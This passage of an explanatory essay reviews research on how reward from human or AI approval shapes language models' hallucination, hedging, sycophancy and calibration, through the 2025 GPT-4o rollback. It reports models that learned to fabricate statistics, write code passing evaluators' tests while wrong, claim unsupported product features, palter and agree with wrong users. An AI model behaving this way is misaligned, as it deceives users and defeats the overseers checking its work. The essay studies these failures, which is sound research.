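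A reader raised this in the comments on Goldberg's essay. Another replied that OpenAI had combined results from three sizes of model, and that in the separate results, training on demonstrations did better than RLHF only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and only modestly. That is hard to reconcile with a combined gap of nine points, unless the three sizes contributed very different numbers of answers. Ouyang and colleagues combined the sizes because they had too little data to separate them reliably, so the separate results are weak evidence. Even if the second reader is right, RLHF did not reduce these errors in the largest model.

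A better reply is that these rates come from tasks where the model is given a text, such as summarising, and Goldberg's argument does not cover those tasks. The rates still show that RLHF can increase fabrication even when annotators have the means to detect it.

TruthfulQA comes closer to measuring what a model knows. Many of its 817 questions invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, calculated from the scores that Ouyang and colleagues report. Language models trained for the purpose judged the answers.

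| Model | Not true | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| After demonstrations | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 29% | 2% | 69% |

Training on demonstrations made this model less likely to state falsehoods, mainly because it more often gave true but unhelpful answers, such as declining to comment. RLHF then reduced falsehoods further and more than doubled the useful true answers. The smaller models gained less, and the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave true answers slightly less often than GPT-3 of the same size.

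This fits Goldberg's argument on questions where raters can recognise the error. An annotator may well know that coughing doesn't stop heart attacks, and the correct answer was probably in the larger models' pretraining data, so RLHF could train them to give it. But RLHF also removed nearly all of the uninformative answers, which is an improvement only when the model has learned the correct answer. When it hasn't, as with a question like Kalai's birthday, an uninformative answer is the best one available.

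### When the scorer always notices

Kang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, using a scorer that had the answer key and so could not miss an error. They dealt with Goldberg's worry about models that never abstain by first teaching the model to abstain. At the start of reinforcement learning, it abstained half the time on MMLU, by choosing a fifth option, E, and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, by saying "I don't know."

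A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version of the experiment abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it scored 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

An answer with probability p of being correct scores 5p − 3 points on average. If abstaining loses 3 points, answering is better whenever p is above zero. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. A blind guess among four options has p = 0.25 and scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first case but worse in the second.

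Both trained models gave mostly right answers to familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more often, while the one that lost no points abstained more often. The scorer was equally accurate in both cases, so Goldberg's remedy also depends on the score for abstaining.

With the same points, the ranking of the two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA example would depend on the score for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. If abstaining scored −3, o4-mini would lead slightly, with an average of −1.80 points a question against −1.90. If abstaining scored 0, GPT-5-thinking-mini would lead, with −0.34 against −1.77.

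Human raters don't have an answer key, so suppose that they miss a share m of the wrong answers and award those 2 points as well. With abstaining at 0, the threshold falls from 0.6 to

(3 − 5m) / (5 − 5m)

If raters miss three errors in ten, answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0.43. If they miss six in ten, even an answer certain to be wrong scores as well on average as abstaining. The same penalty can therefore deter guessing when answers are checked against a key but fail to deter it when people rate them.

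### Reward models guess as well

Kang and colleagues found that reward models also make mistakes on unfamiliar material. They trained some to predict whether an answer was correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In both training datasets, half of the familiar examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one dataset and all incorrect in the other. As test questions became less familiar, predictions moved towards 1 for models trained on the first dataset and towards 0 for models trained on the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

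Even careful raters can cause the Han Solo problem. A rater might look up the birthdays of obscure people and approve only the correct dates. If most of the answers are correct because a stronger model or a person wrote them, nearly every obscure birthday in the data gets a high rating. The reward model can't tell these dates from wrong ones, so it learns to give a high score to any date in a sentence about an obscure person. The language model then trains on that score.

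Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by scoring answers too high than by scoring them too low. They consider long answers that earn 2 points for each true fact and lose 3 for each false one. If the reward model mistakes a false statement for a true one, the language model gains 2 points when it should have lost 3, so training encourages more false statements like it. If the reward model mistakes a true statement for a false one, the language model learns to leave such statements out, which makes the answer shorter but adds no errors.

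Researchers have built reward models they call conservative, which tend to give low scores to claims the models can't assess. The researchers collect the training answers from the same pretrained model that the reward model is built from. When that model writes about someone it knows little about, most of its claims are false and get low ratings. The reward model has the same gaps in knowledge, so it learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores.

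For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, a larger model that states many true facts unknown to Llama 2. Each reward model had 10,000 labelled examples per task, and the two tasks were writing short biographies and describing the plots of films and books. The labels came from FActScore, an automatic system that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved text. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model gave scores far above the true ones, but the conservative one did not.

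Language models trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false facts than those trained with the other reward model, and about as many true ones. They also stated fewer false facts than models trained only on demonstrations, without stating fewer true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, a model trained on demonstrations described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is less detailed but much closer to the truth.

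These models had seven billion parameters and were each trained for one narrow task. Kang and colleagues note that their account fits wholly unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar to a model. The method also depends on accurate labels. If human raters approved false claims in the sampled answers because they sounded right, the reward model would again be trained on unfamiliar claims with high ratings and would no longer be conservative.

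## Do raters mark down answers that express uncertainty?

A model that is unsure of Kalai's birthday can also name a date and hedge it, as in "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July." The approval threshold above compared only plain answers with "I don't know". To include hedged answers we need two more rates, c_h and m_h, which are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve when the model hedges them. Hedging earns more approval than stating the same answer plainly whenever

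p(c − c_h) < (1 − p)(m_h − m)

The left side is the approval the model loses by hedging right answers, and the right side is the approval it gains by hedging wrong ones. With c = 0.9, m = 0.6, c_h = 0.8 and m_h = 0.7, hedging raises expected approval if the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If raters prefer the plain version of wrong answers as well as right ones, the right side is negative and hedging never raises expected approval, however unsure the model is. This would happen if raters couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and liked hedged answers less.

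### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for signs that raters mark down uncertainty in four public datasets of comparisons: OpenAI's WebGPT answers, OpenAI's summaries, a set of synthetic instructions, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations. To classify wording, they read language models' replies to exam questions and collected phrases that signal certainty ("undoubtedly") or uncertainty ("I'm not sure"). They wrote text-matching rules for these phrases, checked samples by hand and repeated the process six times, until the rules were right more than 90% of the time. The final list had 76 expressions of certainty and 105 hedges. An answer with neither counted as plain.

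Raters penalised hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty over plain wording. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that expressed certainty. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain answers 9% more often than ones that expressed certainty.

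Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, written with 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain reply is preferred. The raters' own preference was much weaker. This may be because the answers they compared differed in many ways besides hedging, whereas the replies about capitals differed in little except their phrasing.

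### How people read a plain answer

Expressing certainty may add little to a plain answer because people already take plain answers as certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capitals, each with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent. The participants chose whether to rely on the agent's answer or look it up later. They relied on 89% of the replies that expressed certainty, 86% of the plain ones and just under 10% of the hedged ones. Reliance also varied widely with the exact phrase, from 4% of participants for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 44% for "I think it's".

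Other groups of 25 saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Half of the answers were wrong. When Marvin hedged the wrong answers and sounded sure of the right ones, participants chose well 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin stated five wrong answers with certainty in the first 20 rounds. This group chose well in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's confidence again matched whether the answers were right. For a third group, Marvin hedged five right answers in the early rounds. This group chose well in 66% of the early rounds but 98% of the later ones.

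People can therefore make good use of accurate hedges, and a hedge that loses a model approval may save its user from a mistake.

### Newer reward models and AI judges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the 2023 OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones, including the model that then led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They compared the models' scores for "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

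All five models scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer included the hedge. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9 points for the old model and 23 to 31 for the newer ones, but the old model did little better than chance even on plain answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

The incentive to hedge depends more on the scores for wrong answers. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. The leading model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in only 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset, so m_h was below m in the formula above. The one exception among the five models came from the Allen Institute for AI. It preferred the hedged version in 63% of cases on a set of questions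 with plausible wrong answers, but in only 6% on mathematics.

Training data can change how much a reward model favors hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and contained more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging between two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

Some of the preferences in recent reward models may come from other language models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) notes that the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use judgments from GPT-4-class models, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether five AI judges could recognise correct answers when given a reference answer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model,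 accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90% when they expressed certainty and 48% when they were hedged. For the larger Llama 3 70B, hedging reduced acceptance only from 95% to 92%.

Human judges in the same study based their ratings on correctness and showed no bias against hedges. They had to say whether an answer was correct, whereas preference data usually records which answer someone liked better. The penalty Zhou and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the question raters are asked.

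Their other finding, that added certainty does not raise an answer's score, may not always hold. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, cites later work that found a bias towards high-certainty responses in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on comparisons.

### Is it reasonable to dislike a hedge?

A rater may have good reasons to mark down a hedge. "Possibly" adds nothing useful to the statement that Paris is the capital of France, and if a model hedges every answer, the reader can't tell from the hedges which ones to check. A model can also hedge to avoid being wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, limits hedging to discourage models from using it systematically to raise their scores. It allows more hedges in longer captions and cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit.

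The preference data that Zhou and colleagues analysed can't separate these reasons from a bias against honest uncertainty. They compared chosen and rejected answers without accounting for whether the hedged ones were right, so some may have lost because they were worse answers. A study could separate these explanations by showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge, and recording whether the answer was right and how often the model got that question right over many attempts. Suppose the model is right 99 times in 100 on one question and half the time on another. A rater who dislikes only needless hedges would mark down "I'm not sure" on the first question but not the second, while a biased rater would mark it down on both.

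Raters have little chance of making this distinction in a single comparison, because calibration only shows over many answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect a similar problem explains why both raters and reward models favour the phrase "rather than". They conjecture that the phrase is rewarded when single responses are compared, but that such comparisons can't show how annoying it becomes across a whole text. With hedges, a comparison would show the drawback in one answer but not the benefit across many.

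Fein and colleagues came close to running the study described above on reward models. They separated the questions a reward model got right from those it got wrong. A sensible scorer should accept hedges more readily on the questions it got wrong, because it evidently lacks the knowledge to answer them. But on those questions the leading model still preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 87–100% of cases, compared with 93–100% on the questions it got right. This looks much more like a bias against hedges in general than a bias against needless ones, although the test used only one hedge and measured the reward model's knowledge instead of the answering model's.

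The bias was also fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. Afterward, the leading model scored the direct version higher in 59–74% of cases where it had picked correctly and 23–51% where it had not. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, so the penalty on hedges evidently wasn't necessary for judging answers well.

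### Assertive wording hides errors

Wording can also affect whether raters notice an error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions hidden from the raters. Some instructions asked for a cautious and uncertain style, others for an authoritative one. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

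| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. These rates imply that the crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the faulty authoritative answers and at most 57% of the faulty cautious ones, even if every error they reported was real. An authoritative style would therefore raise the miss rate m, which would raise the reward for guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles and knew what they were testing for.

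Raters' quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This is weaker evidence that raters reward assertiveness itself, because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which made many of the resulting answers less useful.

In another of their experiments, one group of crowdworkers scored overall quality and a second group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less. If raters treat an honest "I don't know" like a refusal, a will be low and guessing will be the better strategy more often.

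### Answers that match the user's beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also looked for signs of sycophancy in raters' choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right for 71% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

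All else equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, but raters were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred an answer that explained the mistake to a persuasive one that agreed with it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing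 answer from 4,096 attempts.

More recent work suggests that much of the preference for agreement is appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

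| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid factual claim is accurate, so the gaps in the second row are not evidence that raters like flattery. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Its raters are members of the public who vote on answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's were crowdworkers playing the user. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is stronger when the person who asked also rates the answer, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. Sharma and colleagues held an answer's other qualities equal and Bhattacharjee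 and colleagues did not, so their results are compatible.

Reward models can still favour agreement with the user even when the user is plainly wrong. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model had answered correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leading model did so in 31%. The method that had worked for hedges failed here because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

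## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The formulas so far used a fixed miss rate m for the raters, but m also depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and raters approve 20% of them, while the other half are polished and raters approve 80%. Raters then miss 50% of the errors. If a reward model predicts these ratings exactly, training at β = 1 makes polished errors 16 times as likely as clumsy ones. About 94% of the remaining errors are then polished, and raters miss 76% of the remaining errors, although they are as careful as before.

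In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested with real people whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They called the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. They presented the work in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

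### Two tasks and 45 evaluators

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in three minutes. The model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, 34 on average.

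The team started with two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and trained both on demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning with three sources of reward. They trained one reading model against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study, and another against a reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

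For programming, the team had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in APPS. They chose this stand-in because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The stand-in's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

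To judge the answers, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. In a trial round, they had removed people who simply agreed with the model. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF. The table gives the results for 250 questions per dataset.

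| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

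Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the comparison uses the same questions. In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin toss after RLHF, even though the team counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

These miss rates would raise the share of abstentions that raters must approve for abstaining to earn more approval than an answer that is certain to be wrong. For the first reading model, that threshold would rise from 41% before RLHF to 65% after.

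Carelessness doesn't explain why evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase either.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, these models' explanations tended to leave evaluators unsure. This suggests that the persuasive errors came mostly from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

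### How the errors got past people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, evaluators found the made-up evidence more convincing. In one case, the model used fabricated statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotation.

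Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, arguments more often stuck to the chosen answer, and their errors were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause and effect.

Faulty programs the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those it wrote afterward could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the later program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the APPS tests. The earlier program passed 58% of the APPS tests, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out. The later programs generally had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the errors evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

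This is to be expected, because the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests. People also check programs with a few easy tests, so a program that works only on easy inputs can pass both checks.

The errors were also hard for software to detect. Researchers had previously trained a model to sabotage programs deliberately, and a detector that used the model's internal activations identified its bad code almost perfectly. A similar detector did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model's programs.

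### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code for the reading task, intending to build on this work. Their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original team's model chose B 88.5% of the time even before RLHF.

During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the omission.

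Chandna and colleagues argue that the model had little to learn except persuasion, because it couldn't find the right answers and the reward model, unable to check them, could only reward how the arguments read. If they are right, the experiment is poor evidence about what Wen and colleagues called a standard RLHF pipeline.

The researchers first ran the original code in the Chatbot Arena setup and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

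A training curve in the paper's appendix rises from 36% to 70%. Part of that rise probably came from the model learning to finish answers in the required format, since 36% is below chance on a choice between two answers.

The rerun covers only one of the three setups, and no people judged the new answers, so it gives no new miss rate. The revised prompts also made the reward model's task easier, because they included an instruction to decide whether the chosen answer was correct and described an automatic check that marks each quotation as found or not found in the story. Raters who compare two chatbot replies don't usually have such a check.

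In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts, but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing stories alone can't explain the original decline. The older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, but the team did not test their effects separately. Their summary attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, which this run does not support.

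This run also doesn't settle whether the original paper's main finding holds. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, but Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly the same. A model stuck near chance could still become more persuasive, and testing for that would require showing its answers to people.

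On programming, Chandna and colleagues inspected the code but did not retrain the model. The code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense programs. This could help explain why the later programs were harder to read, but it explains less well why they passed the evaluators' tests. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

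### Do hurried raters see the story?

The first version of Chandna and colleagues' critique, posted in December 2025, included a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original team. They wrote that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and a reward model without the article imitates them. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories can spend on long texts. They still regard the deception as unintended, because they never explicitly rewarded it or trained the model on examples of it.

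The point about time is partly right, since a rater with three minutes will leave most of a 5,000-token passage unread. Even so, before RLHF, evaluators who had the passage rejected more than half of the wrong answers to the reading questions. A reward model that never sees the passage is probably much worse at catching them.

The judgments used to train one of the reward models also came from people with no time limit. Those people hadn't read the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that they had other help, including a tool that confirmed quotations. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

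### When the model has the facts and the rater does not

In another experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop. The assistant's input always included the relevant facts or showed that they were missing. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

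A customer in this shop wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues tested three versions of the list, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for that feature. They then compared the assistant's claims before and after RLHF. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

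| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After | Left it uncertain, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

After training, the honest answer fell from 62% of replies to 10% when the information was missing. Training raised the odds of claiming that the product had the feature more when the assistant's table had no entry (about 21-fold) than when the table showed that the feature was absent (about 16-fold).

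*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier project that produced the trained models. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the ratings used in training instead of humans. It played the customer, decided whether to buy, and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the product was suitable.

Real people reacted much the same way to a model trained like this. In a study with 200 participants, they rated its service an average of 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding whether to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64%.

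Liang and colleagues trained another model on the simulated customer's judgments after it had seen a simulated outcome. Participants rated that model 3.69 before learning the outcome and 3.71 afterwards, and its regret rate was 23%. Participants rated the two models almost equally at the time of choosing, so it would have been hard to tell from immediate ratings which one was misleading people.

Some misleading replies contain no false statement. An assistant might truthfully mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks, a tactic known as paltering. A rater who checked every sentence would find nothing false. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, as measured by an AI judge. The harm associated with it also grew, from a loss of 0.49 points before RLHF to 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and the best purchase scores 1.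 The frequency of paltering is uncertain because people who labelled such tactics barely agreed with one another, although the AI judge usually matched the majority.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each option as an estimate of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

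1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 0 if the claims closely follow the probabilities, or consistently reverse them, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the products so much as stopped committing to what it knew.

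The setup made it easy to reward deception, because the simulated customer couldn't see the features and gave its judgment before the outcome. The effects outside the shop were much smaller. On a general hallucination test, where higher scores are better, the model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

Even so, the shop experiment helps interpret the dispute over the missing stories. The next table compares what the model and the scorer could see during training.

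| Experiment | Could the model find the answer? | Could the scorer check it? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Usually not | No | Similar accuracy, higher miss rate |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | In most cases it had the full problem | Only with two easy tests | Similar accuracy, higher miss rate |
| Liang and colleagues, shop | Yes, or it could see that the entry was missing | No | More false and unsupported claims |
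| Chandna and colleagues, reading | Yes | Yes | Higher accuracy |

The assistant in the shop could have told the truth every time, but training still made it less truthful. So a model can learn to mislead even when it has the information it needs to be truthful. Accuracy clearly improved only when the scorer could check the answer, as when Wen and colleagues used the answer key. This pattern fits the idea that weak checking is the main cause, but it isn't conclusive because the experiments differ in many other ways.

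### Confidence after training

The models in these experiments were small and trained for narrow tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early result from a large commercial model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark used in the Kang experiments, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the options A to D. In the pretrained model, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was significantly worse.

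OpenAI also tested the two versions on a separate set of exams and found them about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that post-training can change a model's confidence without changing much of what it knows.

One explanation is the training objective. Suppose a pretrained model gives option A a probability of 70% on questions where A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point above the other options, training at β = 0.5 raises A's probability to 95%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident. Pretraining, by contrast, uses a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving each continuation its true probability.

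*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with tests of three related seven-billion-parameter models. The pretrained model and the one trained on demonstrations were better calibrated than the one further trained on comparisons, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is expected, because training on demonstrations, like pretraining, uses a proper scoring rule. Testing all three models also separates the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations, which OpenAI's before-and-after test could not do.

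Post-training does not always make a model's calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen3, a newer family of open models, before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were better calibrated at every size tested, and their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

The chat format may account for part of the loss of calibration where it occurs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in this format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the tuning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

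This kind of calibration also differs from what a rater sees, because a model can be overconfident in its probabilities but cautious in its wording. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 could hedge excessively on harmless requests after RLHF. It also reported large improvements on TruthfulQA after RLHF, much as it had for InstructGPT. The calibration result is evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence track its accuracy less closely, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's wrong answers had become more convincing to people.

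### Is this what ordinary training does?

The criticism does not refute the claim that approval can reward misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues accept the claim in theory and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, of which ChatGPT is the best-documented case. The shop experiment also demonstrates it directly, with simulated raters.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The increases of about 24 points in the reading task came from training in which the model usually lacked the answer and the reward model could never check it, so they are poor estimates of what would happen with the full stories. The 18-point increase in programming is more credible, but it comes from a study with ten evaluators, one small model and a reward that the team designed to imitate superficial checking.

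Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary training on annotators' judgments makes errors harder to catch. Annotators may have guidelines, reference texts and more time than the evaluators had here, and better tools could help them further. But many real questions are harder to check than a choice between two answers about a story.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human study with its faults corrected. A good replication would give both the model and the raters the whole passage, and train the reward model on judgments the raters made under a time limit. New raters with the same time limit would then judge answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

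## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

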